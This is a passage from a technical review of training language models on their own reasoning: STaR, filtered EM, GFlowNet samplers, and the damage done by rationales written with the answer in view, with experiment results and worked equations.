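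The evidence that TRICE beats simpler baselines is weaker. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on answers alone beat STaR and came within 2.4 points of full TRICE. On GSM8K, rejection sampling did better than TRICE, although Phan and colleagues list it in their summary among the methods that TRICE outperforms. TRICE was faster there, reaching high training accuracy in far fewer steps with the same compute per step. It also beat tuning on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which gave 58.6%. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitating human solutions may train the model more on how people phrase their reasoning than on the reasoning itself.

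### Filtered EM

In December 2025, Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, derived the common loop directly from EM. In exact EM, every rationale sampled from the posterior comes with the right answer. Multiplying the gradient of log p(z,y|x) by a reward r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, therefore changes nothing. The next step is to replace the posterior with a proposal q, obtained by prompting the latest model. The answer may now be wrong, so the reward acts as a filter. With one sample per question, the update is

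θ(new) = θ(old) + η × sum over questions of r × ∇ log p(z,ŷ|x), with z and ŷ drawn from q

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η is the learning rate and ŷ is the model's own answer.

Lee, Kveton and colleagues justify this update with a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound as printed, the average over q of r × log p(z,ŷ|x), is uninformative, since a reward of 0 or 1 is never negative and a log-probability is never positive. Restoring terms that don't depend on the new parameters gives a useful version:

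expected reward ≥ average over q of r × (1 + log p(z,ŷ|x) − log q(z,ŷ))

The two sides are equal when q is the model's own distribution. The update therefore raises a lower bound on accuracy, but the bound can become loose as q moves away from what the model would write without help.

They compared four choices of q:

- one attempt without a hint;
- up to five attempts without a hint, stopping at the first right answer;
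- STaR's scheme, with one attempt and then a hinted one if it fails;
- prompt posterior sampling, which always shows the answer and asks the model to explain and justify it.

If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, the first scheme supplies a rationale for it in 10% of rounds and the second in 41%. The test used 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA), with 2,000 training questions each and five rounds of training. Prompt posterior sampling gave the highest accuracy, and its rationales were generally shorter. STaR's scheme always kept more rationales, so a larger training set can't explain the higher accuracy.

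The success of prompt posterior sampling is surprising in theory, because its rationales all come from a distribution other than the true posterior, while the rationales kept from unhinted attempts are true posterior samples. Lee, Kveton and colleagues attribute its success to more informative and compact reasoning, but their evidence is one example, a question about how broken bones heal. Before training, the model went through all four options in order, as instructed, and chose "adaptation". After training, it argued for the right answer, "cell division", from the start and never mentioned the other three. The new rationale is more concise, but it also reads like a defense of an answer already chosen.

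Hints have worked less well in mathematics. Phan and colleagues found that starting from hinted rationales on GSM8K slowed convergence and worsened results. Yao and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, models shown the answer often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the answer anyway.

### Spending more samples on hard questions

Yao and colleagues keep plain rejection sampling but change the number of attempts per question. They start from RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples the same number of responses to every question and trains on the correct ones. With eight attempts each, a question with a 90% success rate yields 7.2 usable rationales on average, and one with a 10% success rate yields 0.8. The training data therefore contain more rationales for easy questions, and the gradient estimates for hard ones are noisy.

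Their method, GVM-RAFT, divides a fixed budget so as to minimize an upper bound on the variance of the gradient. Without a correction for hopeless questions, the solution is

attempts for a question ∝ G / √p

where p is the success rate and G measures the size of the gradient from its right answers. If G is the same for both questions above, the hard one gets three times as many attempts. A shared budget of 16 then gives 4 attempts to the easy question and 12 to the hard one, for an average of 3.6 and 1.2 usable rationales. An additional term cuts the allocation as p approaches zero, because some questions are beyond the model or have a wrong reference answer. The trainer estimates p and G from a set of trial samples.

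With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this roughly halved the number of updates needed when the trainer used 8 samples per question, and cut it to about a quarter with 32. These figures exclude the computation used for the trial samples. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.42% to 39.64%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 49.06% to 49.13%, so the benefit there was mostly speed. The same allocation also improved the accuracy of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger.

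### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The filter in all these methods checks only the final answer, so a flawed rationale passes if its answer is correct. Phan and colleagues give an example from a model trained with TRICE. In the problem, Samantha's last name has three fewer letters than Bobbie's, and Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's name has ten and Samantha's has seven. The model counted five letters in "Grey", doubled that to ten, and did not add back the two letters. The errors canceled out, so it still answered seven.

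The more easily bad reasoning can lead to the right answer, the more of it passes the filter. Suppose 60% of a model's rationales are sound and always end in the right answer, while the other 40% end in a random guess. With five options, unsound rationales make up 12% of those that pass the filter. With two options, they make up 25%, and if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, they make up less than 0.1%. This fits Phan and colleagues' observation that right answers for wrong reasons were much less common on GSM8K than on the mostly multiple-choice BIG-Bench Hard. Zelikman and colleagues likewise warn that STaR collects many poor rationales when there are only two possible answers. A preference between two responses also has only two possible answers, so the filter is particularly weak for training reward models.

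Further rounds should help, since each one multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound rationales by five in the five-option case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that rewarding only the answer still favors correct reasoning on the training questions, though this is not guaranteed to carry over to other questions. The improvement in the example depends on unsound reasoning failing more often than sound reasoning. If a model can recall the answer without working it out, both kinds succeed equally often and the filter doesn't separate them.

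In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of such recall in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with rewards for right answers. When they made it answer without working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had contained a "miracle step", a sudden jump to the right result from working that didn't lead there. It was 63% for problems where the written solution had other kinds of flaws. They suspect memorization but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

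Checking the reasoning as well as the answer greatly lowered the model's measured ability. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, the model got the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of problems. It reached the right answer by sound reasoning on only 26.7% of problems, according to an AI judge whose verdicts agreed well with those of human experts.

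Estimates of how often right answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely, partly because researchers define flawed reasoning differently. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports annotated errors in 3.5% of solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 44% to 63% on GSM8K for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using its own scoring threshold. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 right answers (6.6%) scored no more than 3 out of 7 for their reasoning. That score counts how many steps of a reference solution appear, so it may penalize valid alternative solutions. The higher error rates on harder problems in *ProcessBench* are a particular concern for TRICE and GVM-RAFT, because both give hard questions more influence on training.

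More capable models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had rested on unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with unsound reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with unsound reasoning. These figures are not general error rates because they chose the questions for this weakness.

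Mang and colleagues then replaced the reward for right answers with a score for the whole solution, based on a separate rubric for each problem. The share of AIME problems solved at least once by sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. The method also loses the main practical advantage of the latent-variable approach, which is that it needs only questions and answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write the rubrics and supply the example scores that trained the grader.

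## What models learn from rationales written with the answer in view

By showing the model the right answer, STaR's hint step and prompt posterior sampling yield usable rationales even for questions that the model can't solve. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for showing the answer. Let S be any measure of a rationale's usefulness, and let L be p(y|x,z). Then

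average S under the posterior = average S under the prior + Cov(L, S) / p(y|x)

Posterior rationales are therefore at least as useful on average, provided that useful rationales don't tend to make the right label less likely.

This argument concerns the true posterior, but training on rationales a model writes with the answer in its prompt can do a lot of damage.

### One generator, two prompts

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran a controlled test of this. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that writes a long rationale before it answers. It wrote rationales for the same math problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem, while the answer-conditioned prompt added the right answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.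 Lee, Lee and colleagues sampled two rationales per prompt and kept the first that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, using the 935 problems that had a usable rationale of both kinds, and tested both copies without showing them any answers. The table gives the percentage right, averaged over three training runs:

| Test | Trained on answer-blind rationales | Trained on answer-conditioned rationales |
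|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition math) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its own answer-blind rationales barely changed that score, while training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it a lot. There was no loss on the easiest MATH-500 problems and a loss of about 20 points on the two hardest levels. AIME has only 60 problems, and the gap there is about 16 of them, but it was almost the same size in all three runs.

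The correctness filter can't detect this, because every rationale in both sets ends in the right answer. A separate programming experiment had the same outcome. The model saw a reference solution, and the filter kept only code that passed its tests. After training on that code, the model solved 58.8% of new problems, compared with 68.3% after answer-blind training.

Short rationales alone don't cause the damage. The answer-conditioned rationales were shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the answer-blind ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned partner, keeping the right answer at the end. The model trained on these shortened rationales still scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

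At test time, the copy trained on the shorter, answer-conditioned rationales wrote more than the other copy, averaging 17,900 characters compared with 13,900. It gave no answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy. On problems where both copies finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate. Lee, Lee and colleagues say it never learned to derive an unknown answer and so writes at length without converging. But Qwen3-8B could solve these problems before the training, so this copy must have lost a skill rather than failed to learn one.

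They also left the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. Asking for reasoning that arrives at the answer lowered the MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Telling the model to derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end reduced the loss to 4.3 points. Two neutral instructions, labeled "final-check" and "out-of-band", reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7 points. The last two losses may be understated by about a point, because the training software differed slightly and an answer-blind copy trained the same way scored 96.2% in its only run. Even so, most of the harm comes from asking the model to argue toward the answer, and little from showing it the answer.

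### Stating the answer early

To see how the two kinds of rationale differ, Lee, Lee and colleagues located the first mention of the right answer in each, as a fraction of the rationale's length. They then computed

answer-first rate = rationales that first mention the answer before 0.2 / all rationales

The rate was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned rationales, 36.0% under the instruction to derive the solution first, and 26.6% for the answer-blind rationales. The answer-blind rate is well above zero, probably because a short answer such as 2 often appears in early working by chance.

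They next split the 935 answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that mention the answer early and 497 that mention it later or not at all, and trained a separate copy on each group. The problems in the two groups might differ, so they also trained copies on the answer-blind rationales for the same problems. The MATH-500 scores from one training run were:

| Problem group | Answer-blind rationales | Answer-conditioned rationales |
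|---|---|---|
| Answer mentioned early (438) | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| Answer mentioned later or never (497) | 94.8 | 86.2 |

Early-answer rationales did 22.0 points worse than late-answer ones, and the problems themselves account for only 0.8 points of that gap. The remaining 21.2 points fell to 16.9 when averaged over three runs. Discarding the early-answer rationales therefore helps, but it is only a partial fix because the late-answer ones still lowered performance by 8.6 points.

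Deleting the one line in each early-answer rationale that first states the answer removed about 1.4% of the text and raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. It seems likely that much of the reasoning was usable and that the model mainly learned to state an answer before working it out. An answer stated first is harmless when it is in the prompt, but otherwise it is a guess. Lee, Lee and colleagues describe answer-conditioned rationales as justifications that contain no real search for the answer, but if that were the main problem, deleting a line should hardly help, since it adds no search.

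The habit carried over to some extent. On MATH-500, the copy trained on answer-conditioned rationales stated its final answer early in 48.7% of its outputs, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind copy. Its longer outputs explain part of the difference, because a fixed fraction of a longer text covers more words. When "early" was measured in characters rather than as a fraction of the output, the gap on problems that both copies solved was only 2 to 4 points.

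A developer can measure the answer-first rate before training anything. Across eight models, the increase in this rate when the answer was visible had a correlation of 0.96 with the later drop in MATH-500 score. The rate didn't increase for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which lost 1.2 points, and it rose by 26.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 29.8. Before training an Nvidia model, Lee, Lee and colleagues also predicted that it would lose 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6. They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest increase, because both of its trained copies fell into repetitive loops and scored below 5%.

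### Why exact EM doesn't have this problem

Exact EM also trains on rationales chosen with the answer in view, and it never lowers the marginal likelihood of the training data. But the model could have generated those rationales without the answer, as it did the answer-blind rationales that passed the filter. Lee, Lee and colleagues write P(c | q, a) for the distribution of rationales c that the model generates with both the question q and the answer a in its prompt. The posterior has the same notation, but Bayes' rule doesn't link this distribution to what the model would generate without the answer.

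Suppose a model either derives its answer, which succeeds 80% of the time, or states an answer first and then defends it, which succeeds 20% of the time. If it derives its answer in 95% of attempts, it is right 77% of the time. Derivations make up 98.7% of its successes, so one exact round of EM raises its accuracy to 79%. With the correct answer in the prompt, both kinds of rationale always succeed. If the model then writes equal numbers of each, fine-tuning on them makes it state an answer first half the time, and its accuracy without the answer in the prompt falls to 50%.

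The same data would improve a weak model. A model that derives the answer in only 30% of attempts starts at 38% accuracy and would also end up at 50%, although exact EM would bring it to 58%.

The ELBO from the first section rises even as the strong model gets worse. With q set to the half-and-half mixture, fine-tuning raises the ELBO from −1.75 to −0.92, while the true log-likelihood falls from −0.26 to −0.69. In exact EM, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood at the start of each round, so raising the ELBO must also raise the likelihood. Here they start 1.49 apart, and training narrows the gap partly by lowering the likelihood.

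The importance weights that STaR leaves out could correct the mixture. A derivation's weight is its unaided probability times its success rate, divided by its share when the answer is visible. In the strong model, that would be 0.95 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.52. An announcement's weight would be 0.02, and these weights restore the posterior exactly. But real rationales have thousands of tokens, and each token contributes a factor to the weight. If these factors average 0.99 over 5,000 tokens, the weight is about 10⁻²². A few rationales would dominate the sum and make the update very noisy. None of the experiments here applies such a weight. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a sampler to match the posterior.

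### Lost expressions of doubt

A model that can see the answer also has less reason to express doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a stronger form of help, a full worked solution. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and counted ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 difficult problems, the unaided model wrote about 13,100 tokens per response, including 182.5 of these words. With the full solution in view, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, including 8.8 of them. The rate fell from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5, so shorter responses don't fully explain the drop.

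They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 90.9% after training on unaided responses, and to 65.5% after training on solution-guided ones. The solution-guided responses were about a sixth as long, and this comparison did not control for length, so their lack of doubt may not explain the whole drop.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which two models trained on 800 of their own correct rationales with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and four problems.

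The objectives in the first section don't directly penalize this change, so rationales written with the solution in view can teach the model to write with a confidence that is justified only if the writer already knows the answer. This is a problem for verbal calibration as well as accuracy.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose three measures of how much a rationale depends on the answer. They mostly study chat questions, so the answer y here is a whole response, not just a number.

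Lexical anchoring measures how many of the response's distinctive words appear in the rationale:

Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in z, count of w in y) / Σ idf(w) × count of w in y

The sums run over the content words of the response that aren't already in the question. The factor idf(w) gives rare words more weight. A score of 1 means the rationale uses each of these words at least as often as the response does.

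Trajectory anchoring measures how much the response reduces the model's uncertainty while it is writing the rationale:

average over positions t of [H(next token | x, z up to t) − H(next token | x, y, z up to t)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two next words are equally likely without the response, the entropy is 0.693. If seeing the response makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.325, so that position contributes 0.368. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measure this drop at only five points in each rationale.

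Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the response is to predict after reading the rationale:

[ℓ(y|x,z) − ℓ(y|x)] / [−ℓ(y|x)], restricted to values from 0 to 1

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the response. If ℓ rises from −2 to −1.5, the score is 0.25. A sound derivation should also make its conclusion predictable, so a high score isn't necessarily bad. The numerator is close to the log of the posterior-to-prior ratio in the first section, so latent-variable training favors the rationales that score high.

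Peng and colleagues used these measures to test an obvious remedy, which is to let the model see the response but tell it not to reveal it until the end. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, on a scale where 0 corresponds to answer-blind rationales and 50 to roughly the middle of the four methods:

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
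| Hide the response | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the response, stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton-guided | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the response slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring by about 11%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the response to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up doing so. They didn't test this mechanism directly, and the increase was much smaller on Qwen3-8B, from 49.6 to 50.8 with the ordinary wording and 50.4 with the stronger one. It is safer to conclude that hiding the response doesn't reduce the model's dependence on it. Hiding the response also makes the rationale less faithful, because readers can no longer see that the response guided it.

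This seems to conflict with the math experiment, where a similar instruction to save the answer for the end recovered most of the lost accuracy. But that instruction also required the model to derive the solution from scratch. Trajectory anchoring is also a property of the rationales themselves, while the math experiment measured the accuracy of a model trained on rationales.

### Skeleton-guided reasoning

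Peng and colleagues' own remedy has the model plan the rationale before writing it:

1. The model sees the question and the response and writes a skeleton, which is a list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of what to do. The description should leave out results, so it would say "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5".
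2. The model writes the full rationale by following the skeleton, with the response still in view.

The aim is to give the model something to follow other than the response. In a distilled version, Peng and colleagues fine-tune a larger model to write in this format, then train the target model on the larger model's output.

Qwen3-8B scored 50.8% on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, after training on neutral rationales. It scored 56.3% with skeleton-guided rationales, 59.5% with the distilled version, and 52.8% with the strongly worded instruction to hide the response. On MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, that instruction lowered the score from 38.2% to 33.0%, while the distilled skeleton method raised it to 41.2%.

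In mathematics, however, training lowered the model's score. On AIME 2025 it scored 70.0% before training, compared with 33.3% after training on neutral rationales, 40.0% on skeleton-guided ones and 44.2% on the distilled version. The skeletons therefore recovered only part of the loss. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to writing the rationales with the response visible and to the lack of competition mathematics in their 100,000 training questions. They didn't train a model on answer-blind rationales for this test, so the two causes can't be separated.

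They did make such a comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 questions. Answer-blind rationales scored 45.2%, neutral answer-conditioned ones 44.0%, skeleton-guided ones 48.2% and the distilled version 55.1%. Showing the response therefore lowered the score by only about one point on open-ended chat, and adding the skeleton raised it above the answer-blind score. The distilled version's further gain may come partly from its specially trained teacher.

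### Why showing the answer helped on multiple-choice tests

Lee, Kveton and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results on three sets of multiple-choice questions by always showing the answer. One explanation is that the harm arises only when the model has to derive its answer. Choosing an option often depends more on knowledge than on a long search, so the training has less to damage. The MMLU and GPQA-Diamond scores in this section's first table fit this explanation, since neither shows a reliable difference. Kim and colleagues report a similar contrast between subjects. When a model was trained to match a copy of itself that could see the solution, its scores rose quickly in chemistry but fell in mathematics.

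But the multiple-choice evidence is weaker than it looks. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained on math rationales and used multiple-choice questions only for testing, so they never tried the kind of training that worked for Lee, Kveton and colleagues. Their untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while Peng and colleagues measured 58.1% for the same model. A test that understates the model's ability might miss damage to it. Even if the training did no harm, that wouldn't explain why showing the answer beat the alternatives.

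Several other differences could matter:

- **Model strength.** Lee, Kveton and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter models with more room to improve. A weaker model can gain from answer-conditioned rationales, as in the invented example above. A real case is the DeepSeek-distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which went from 79.6% to 82.4% on MATH-500 in the experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues. But answer-blind rationales took it to 89.7%, so weakness alone can't explain why showing the answer came out ahead.
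- **Prompt.** Their instruction to justify the given answer resembles the harmful one in the math experiment, but the accompanying request to discuss all four options may have delayed the verdict.
- **Training.** They ran five rounds and generated new rationales in each, with a learning rate of at most 0.000003. Lee, Lee and colleagues made one pass over a fixed set at 0.00002, about seven times higher.
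- **Lucky guesses.** With four options, an unsound answer-blind rationale passes the filter fairly often, which makes answer-blind sampling easier to beat.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The evidence against hints is more consistent for strong models on mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues also imitated STaR by adding answer-conditioned rationales only for problems the model had failed to solve unaided. These rationales made up 45.8% of the training set for Qwen3-8B and lowered its MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though they covered additional problems.

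### Fine-tuning on answers alone

Leaving rationales out of the training data creates a different problem, because models can stop producing them. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose target responses had a short explanation and an answer but no separate rationale. Reasoning-trace collapse is their term for the gradual loss of complete, non-empty rationales during such training. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a valid rationale fell to 0% while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss.

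On GSM8K, which wasn't part of the training, Qwen3-8B still wrote a valid rationale 60% of the time under its default format. Its accuracy was 98% when it did and 80% overall, so it could still reason well but did so less often.

In latent-variable terms, this training treats the missing rationale as an observed, empty one. When the training text contains an empty rationale block, the model learns both to leave the block empty and to answer without reasoning. Twist and colleagues therefore excluded the empty block from the loss, so that the model was no longer trained directly to leave it empty. This preserved most valid rationales on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B and prevented total collapse in chemistry. It was less effective for Olmo-3-7B, which tended to start rationales and leave them unfinished. Training that model on rationales written by GPT-5-mini lowered the share of its GSM8K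 responses with a valid rationale to only 22%.

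## GFlowNets and Variational Reasoning: learning to sample rationales given the answer

Prompting a model with the answer yields rationales quickly, but their distribution can be far from the posterior. A more principled option is to train a model until its rationales follow the posterior, at least approximately. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later sample takes no more computation than ordinary text generation.

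### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Hu and colleagues train their sampler as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that researchers first developed to propose varied candidates in scientific discovery. Most reinforcement learning pushes a model toward the text with the highest reward. A GFlowNet instead learns to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward here is

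R(z) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

and a frozen copy of the original model supplies both factors. The posterior is proportional to this product, so a sampler that gets the proportions right samples from the posterior, and the trainer never has to compute p(y|x).

In the first section's example, the rewards are 0.30 for "A is correct", 0.19 for "A is longer" and 0.06 for "B is more polite". A model that maximized this reward would write "A is correct" every time. A GFlowNet would write the three with probabilities of 0.545, 0.345 and 0.109. "A is longer" is a bad reason, but it still gets more than a third of the probability because a GFlowNet is trained to match the posterior, not to improve on it.

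The training loss compares the points at which a rationale could stop. For every pair of positions i < j in a sampled rationale, it adds the square of

log [R(z up to i) × q(tokens from i+1 to j) × q(stop at j)] − log [R(z up to j) × q(stop at i)]

where q is the sampler, and each of its probabilities depends on the text so far. The difference is zero when the odds of stopping at i, as against continuing to j and stopping there, equal the ratio of the two rewards. Suppose "A is correct" has a reward of 0.30 and "A is correct and clear" has a reward of 0.10. If the sampler stops after "correct" half the time and otherwise adds "and clear" and stops, the difference is log 3 = 1.10, and the loss is 1.21. The loss falls to zero when the sampler stops after "correct" 75% of the time.

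Since a perfect sampler has zero loss on every possible text, the training texts can come from any source that can produce all of them, whereas a plain policy gradient needs samples from the current model. Hu and colleagues train on a mix of fresh samples from the sampler, samples drawn at an altered temperature, and stored rationales from earlier.

Hu and colleagues used a toy task to show how GFlowNet training differs from reward maximization. They asked GPT-J for random integers between 0 and 100, which it produces very unevenly. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, taught it to produce valid integers but left the distribution skewed, because rewarding all valid integers equally doesn't favor the rare ones. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

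In the reasoning experiments, the sampler's prompt contains only the question. The answer affects training only through the reward, so the sampler can't learn to produce rationales that justify an answer given in the prompt. Leaving out the answer works because each question has a single right answer, so the posterior depends only on the question. It also lets the sampler handle new questions. Hu and colleagues put the ending in the prompt only when the task was to write the missing sentence of a story, where the ending is also available at test time.

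The main test was addition and subtraction with GPT-J and a calculator that accepts only two terms at a time, so the rationale has to break the problem into steps. Training used problems with three or four numbers:

| Method | Three numbers (%) | Four numbers (%) | Five numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
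| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO found rationales with high rewards that weren't valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because the frozen model's scores don't separate good rationales from bad ones. The GFlowNet was more robust because it spreads its probability over many rationales. It also started with 50 worked solutions in its store, alongside 1,000 problems with answers only, so the rationales weren't entirely latent. Those solutions may account for part of its lead over PPO.

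The other reasoning test was to classify sentences from movie reviews as fact or opinion, with very few labeled examples. The sampler generated ten rationales per sentence, and the majority answer was the final one. This reached 71.4% accuracy with 10 examples and 81.1% with 20, compared with 64.3% and 69.1% for fine-tuning on the labels alone. With 50 examples, fine-tuning on labels was slightly better, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the answering model on the sampled rationales, which amounts to one M-step of EM. Accuracy rose to 75.2% with 10 examples and 89.9% with 50, but fell to 78.7% with 20.

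### Longer rationales and averaging over them

These rationales were short. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to questions about images, where a rationale may have around 1,000 tokens. The GFlowNet loss requires a reward at every possible stopping point, which takes a lot of computation for long texts, so the paper's system, LaCoT, computes the reward at every eighth token and interpolates between them. Unrestricted exploration also led the model to produce meaningless text, so LaCoT compares each sampled rationale with a reference rationale and discards those that score too far below it, with a threshold that tightens over the first 50 steps. Teacher models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the references, so the training data again contained rationales.

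At test time, LaCoT samples N rationales, generates an answer after each, and ranks the answers by

score = average of p(z,y|x) / (number of tokens in z and y)

Sun and colleagues present this score as an estimate of the marginal likelihood, but it is biased because the rationales come from the sampler q and the score doesn't divide each p(z,y|x) by q(z|x). A probable rationale therefore counts twice, once because q generates it often and again because p(z,y|x) is large. Dividing by length moves the score further from a probability. The score can still rank answers well, but a score of 0.7 wouldn't mean that an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

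With 7 billion parameters, LaCoT scored 68.4% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and 62.2% when it instead chose the answer with the highest length-normalized likelihood. That alternative is a weak baseline. On MathVerse, another visual mathematics test, the 3-billion-parameter LaCoT scored only 21.2% with it, below the 26.1% of the model it was built on. The comparison also did not include majority voting.

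A more informative test applied the averaging to the 7-billion-parameter model without GFlowNet training. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 64.4% on MathVista and from 50.6% to 51.6% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. LaCoT reached 68.4% and 54.9%, so most of its gain on these tests came from training. The MathVerse evidence is less clear because Sun and colleagues report two scores for LaCoT, 43.3% in their main results and 39.7% in their comparison of ranking methods. Averaging without GFlowNet training scored 38.9%.

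### Variational Reasoning

Zhou and colleagues give the sampler a hint containing the right answer, as STaR does, but train it to use the hint without depending on it. Their method, Variational Reasoning, has two models: a reasoning model p, which sees only the question, and a posterior q, which also sees the hint. The steps are:

1. Fine-tune the base model on problems with worked rationales to get an initial reasoning model.
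2. Train q, a separate copy of the base model, to approximate the posterior.
3. Have q write eight rationales and answers for each problem.
4. Weight each rationale, and fine-tune the final reasoning model on the results.

The weights come from the importance-weighted bound. Its gradient is a weighted average of ∇ log p(z,y|x) over the samples from q, where each sample's weight is proportional to

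[p(z|x) / q(z|x,hint)] × p(correct|x,z)

The first factor is large for rationales that the model might have written unaided and small for those that depend on the hint. The second is the probability that the model answers correctly after the rationale. This includes every correct form of the answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so Zhou and colleagues usually estimate it by generating several answers after each rationale and checking them. They could instead pick one correct form at random and multiply its probability by the number of forms. With four forms and a 50% chance of a correct answer, that estimate has a worst-case variance of 0.75 per draw, compared with 0.25 for generating and checking.

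### Why the sampler learns from unaided rationales

Zhou and colleagues rejected the obvious way to train q, which is to maximize the same bound. With one sample, this minimizes the reverse KL divergence. They rejected it partly because q might copy the answer into the rationale. They also mention unexpected behavior in pilot runs but give no figures.

The ELBO explains why a sampler that is given the answer may simply state it. A rationale that states the right answer makes the label almost certain, so it scores about as well on the first term as a full derivation. Only the KL term penalizes it. In the previous section's example of a strong model, rationales that state the right answer before any working make up 1.3% of the posterior. A sampler that always stated the answer first would have a reverse KL of −log 0.013 = 4.3, while one that always derived it would have a reverse KL of only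 0.013. The objective therefore clearly favors derivation, but training can compare only the rationales that q actually writes. If q starts out copying the answer it was given, its samples contain few derivations, and the signal favoring them is hard to detect amid the noise from thousands of token probabilities.

With forward KL, the samples come from the reasoning model instead of q. The reasoning model writes rationales without the hint, and the trainer weights each one by how often it leads to a correct answer. The trainer then fine-tunes q to produce the successful rationales with the hint in its prompt. These rationales can't copy the hint, because the model that wrote them couldn't see it. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 for each question also stops easy questions from dominating.

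The drawback is that q has no successful rationales to imitate for problems the reasoning model never solves, so it must generalize from easier problems. Those unsolved problems are also the ones where a hint would be most useful.

### Results and the role of the hint

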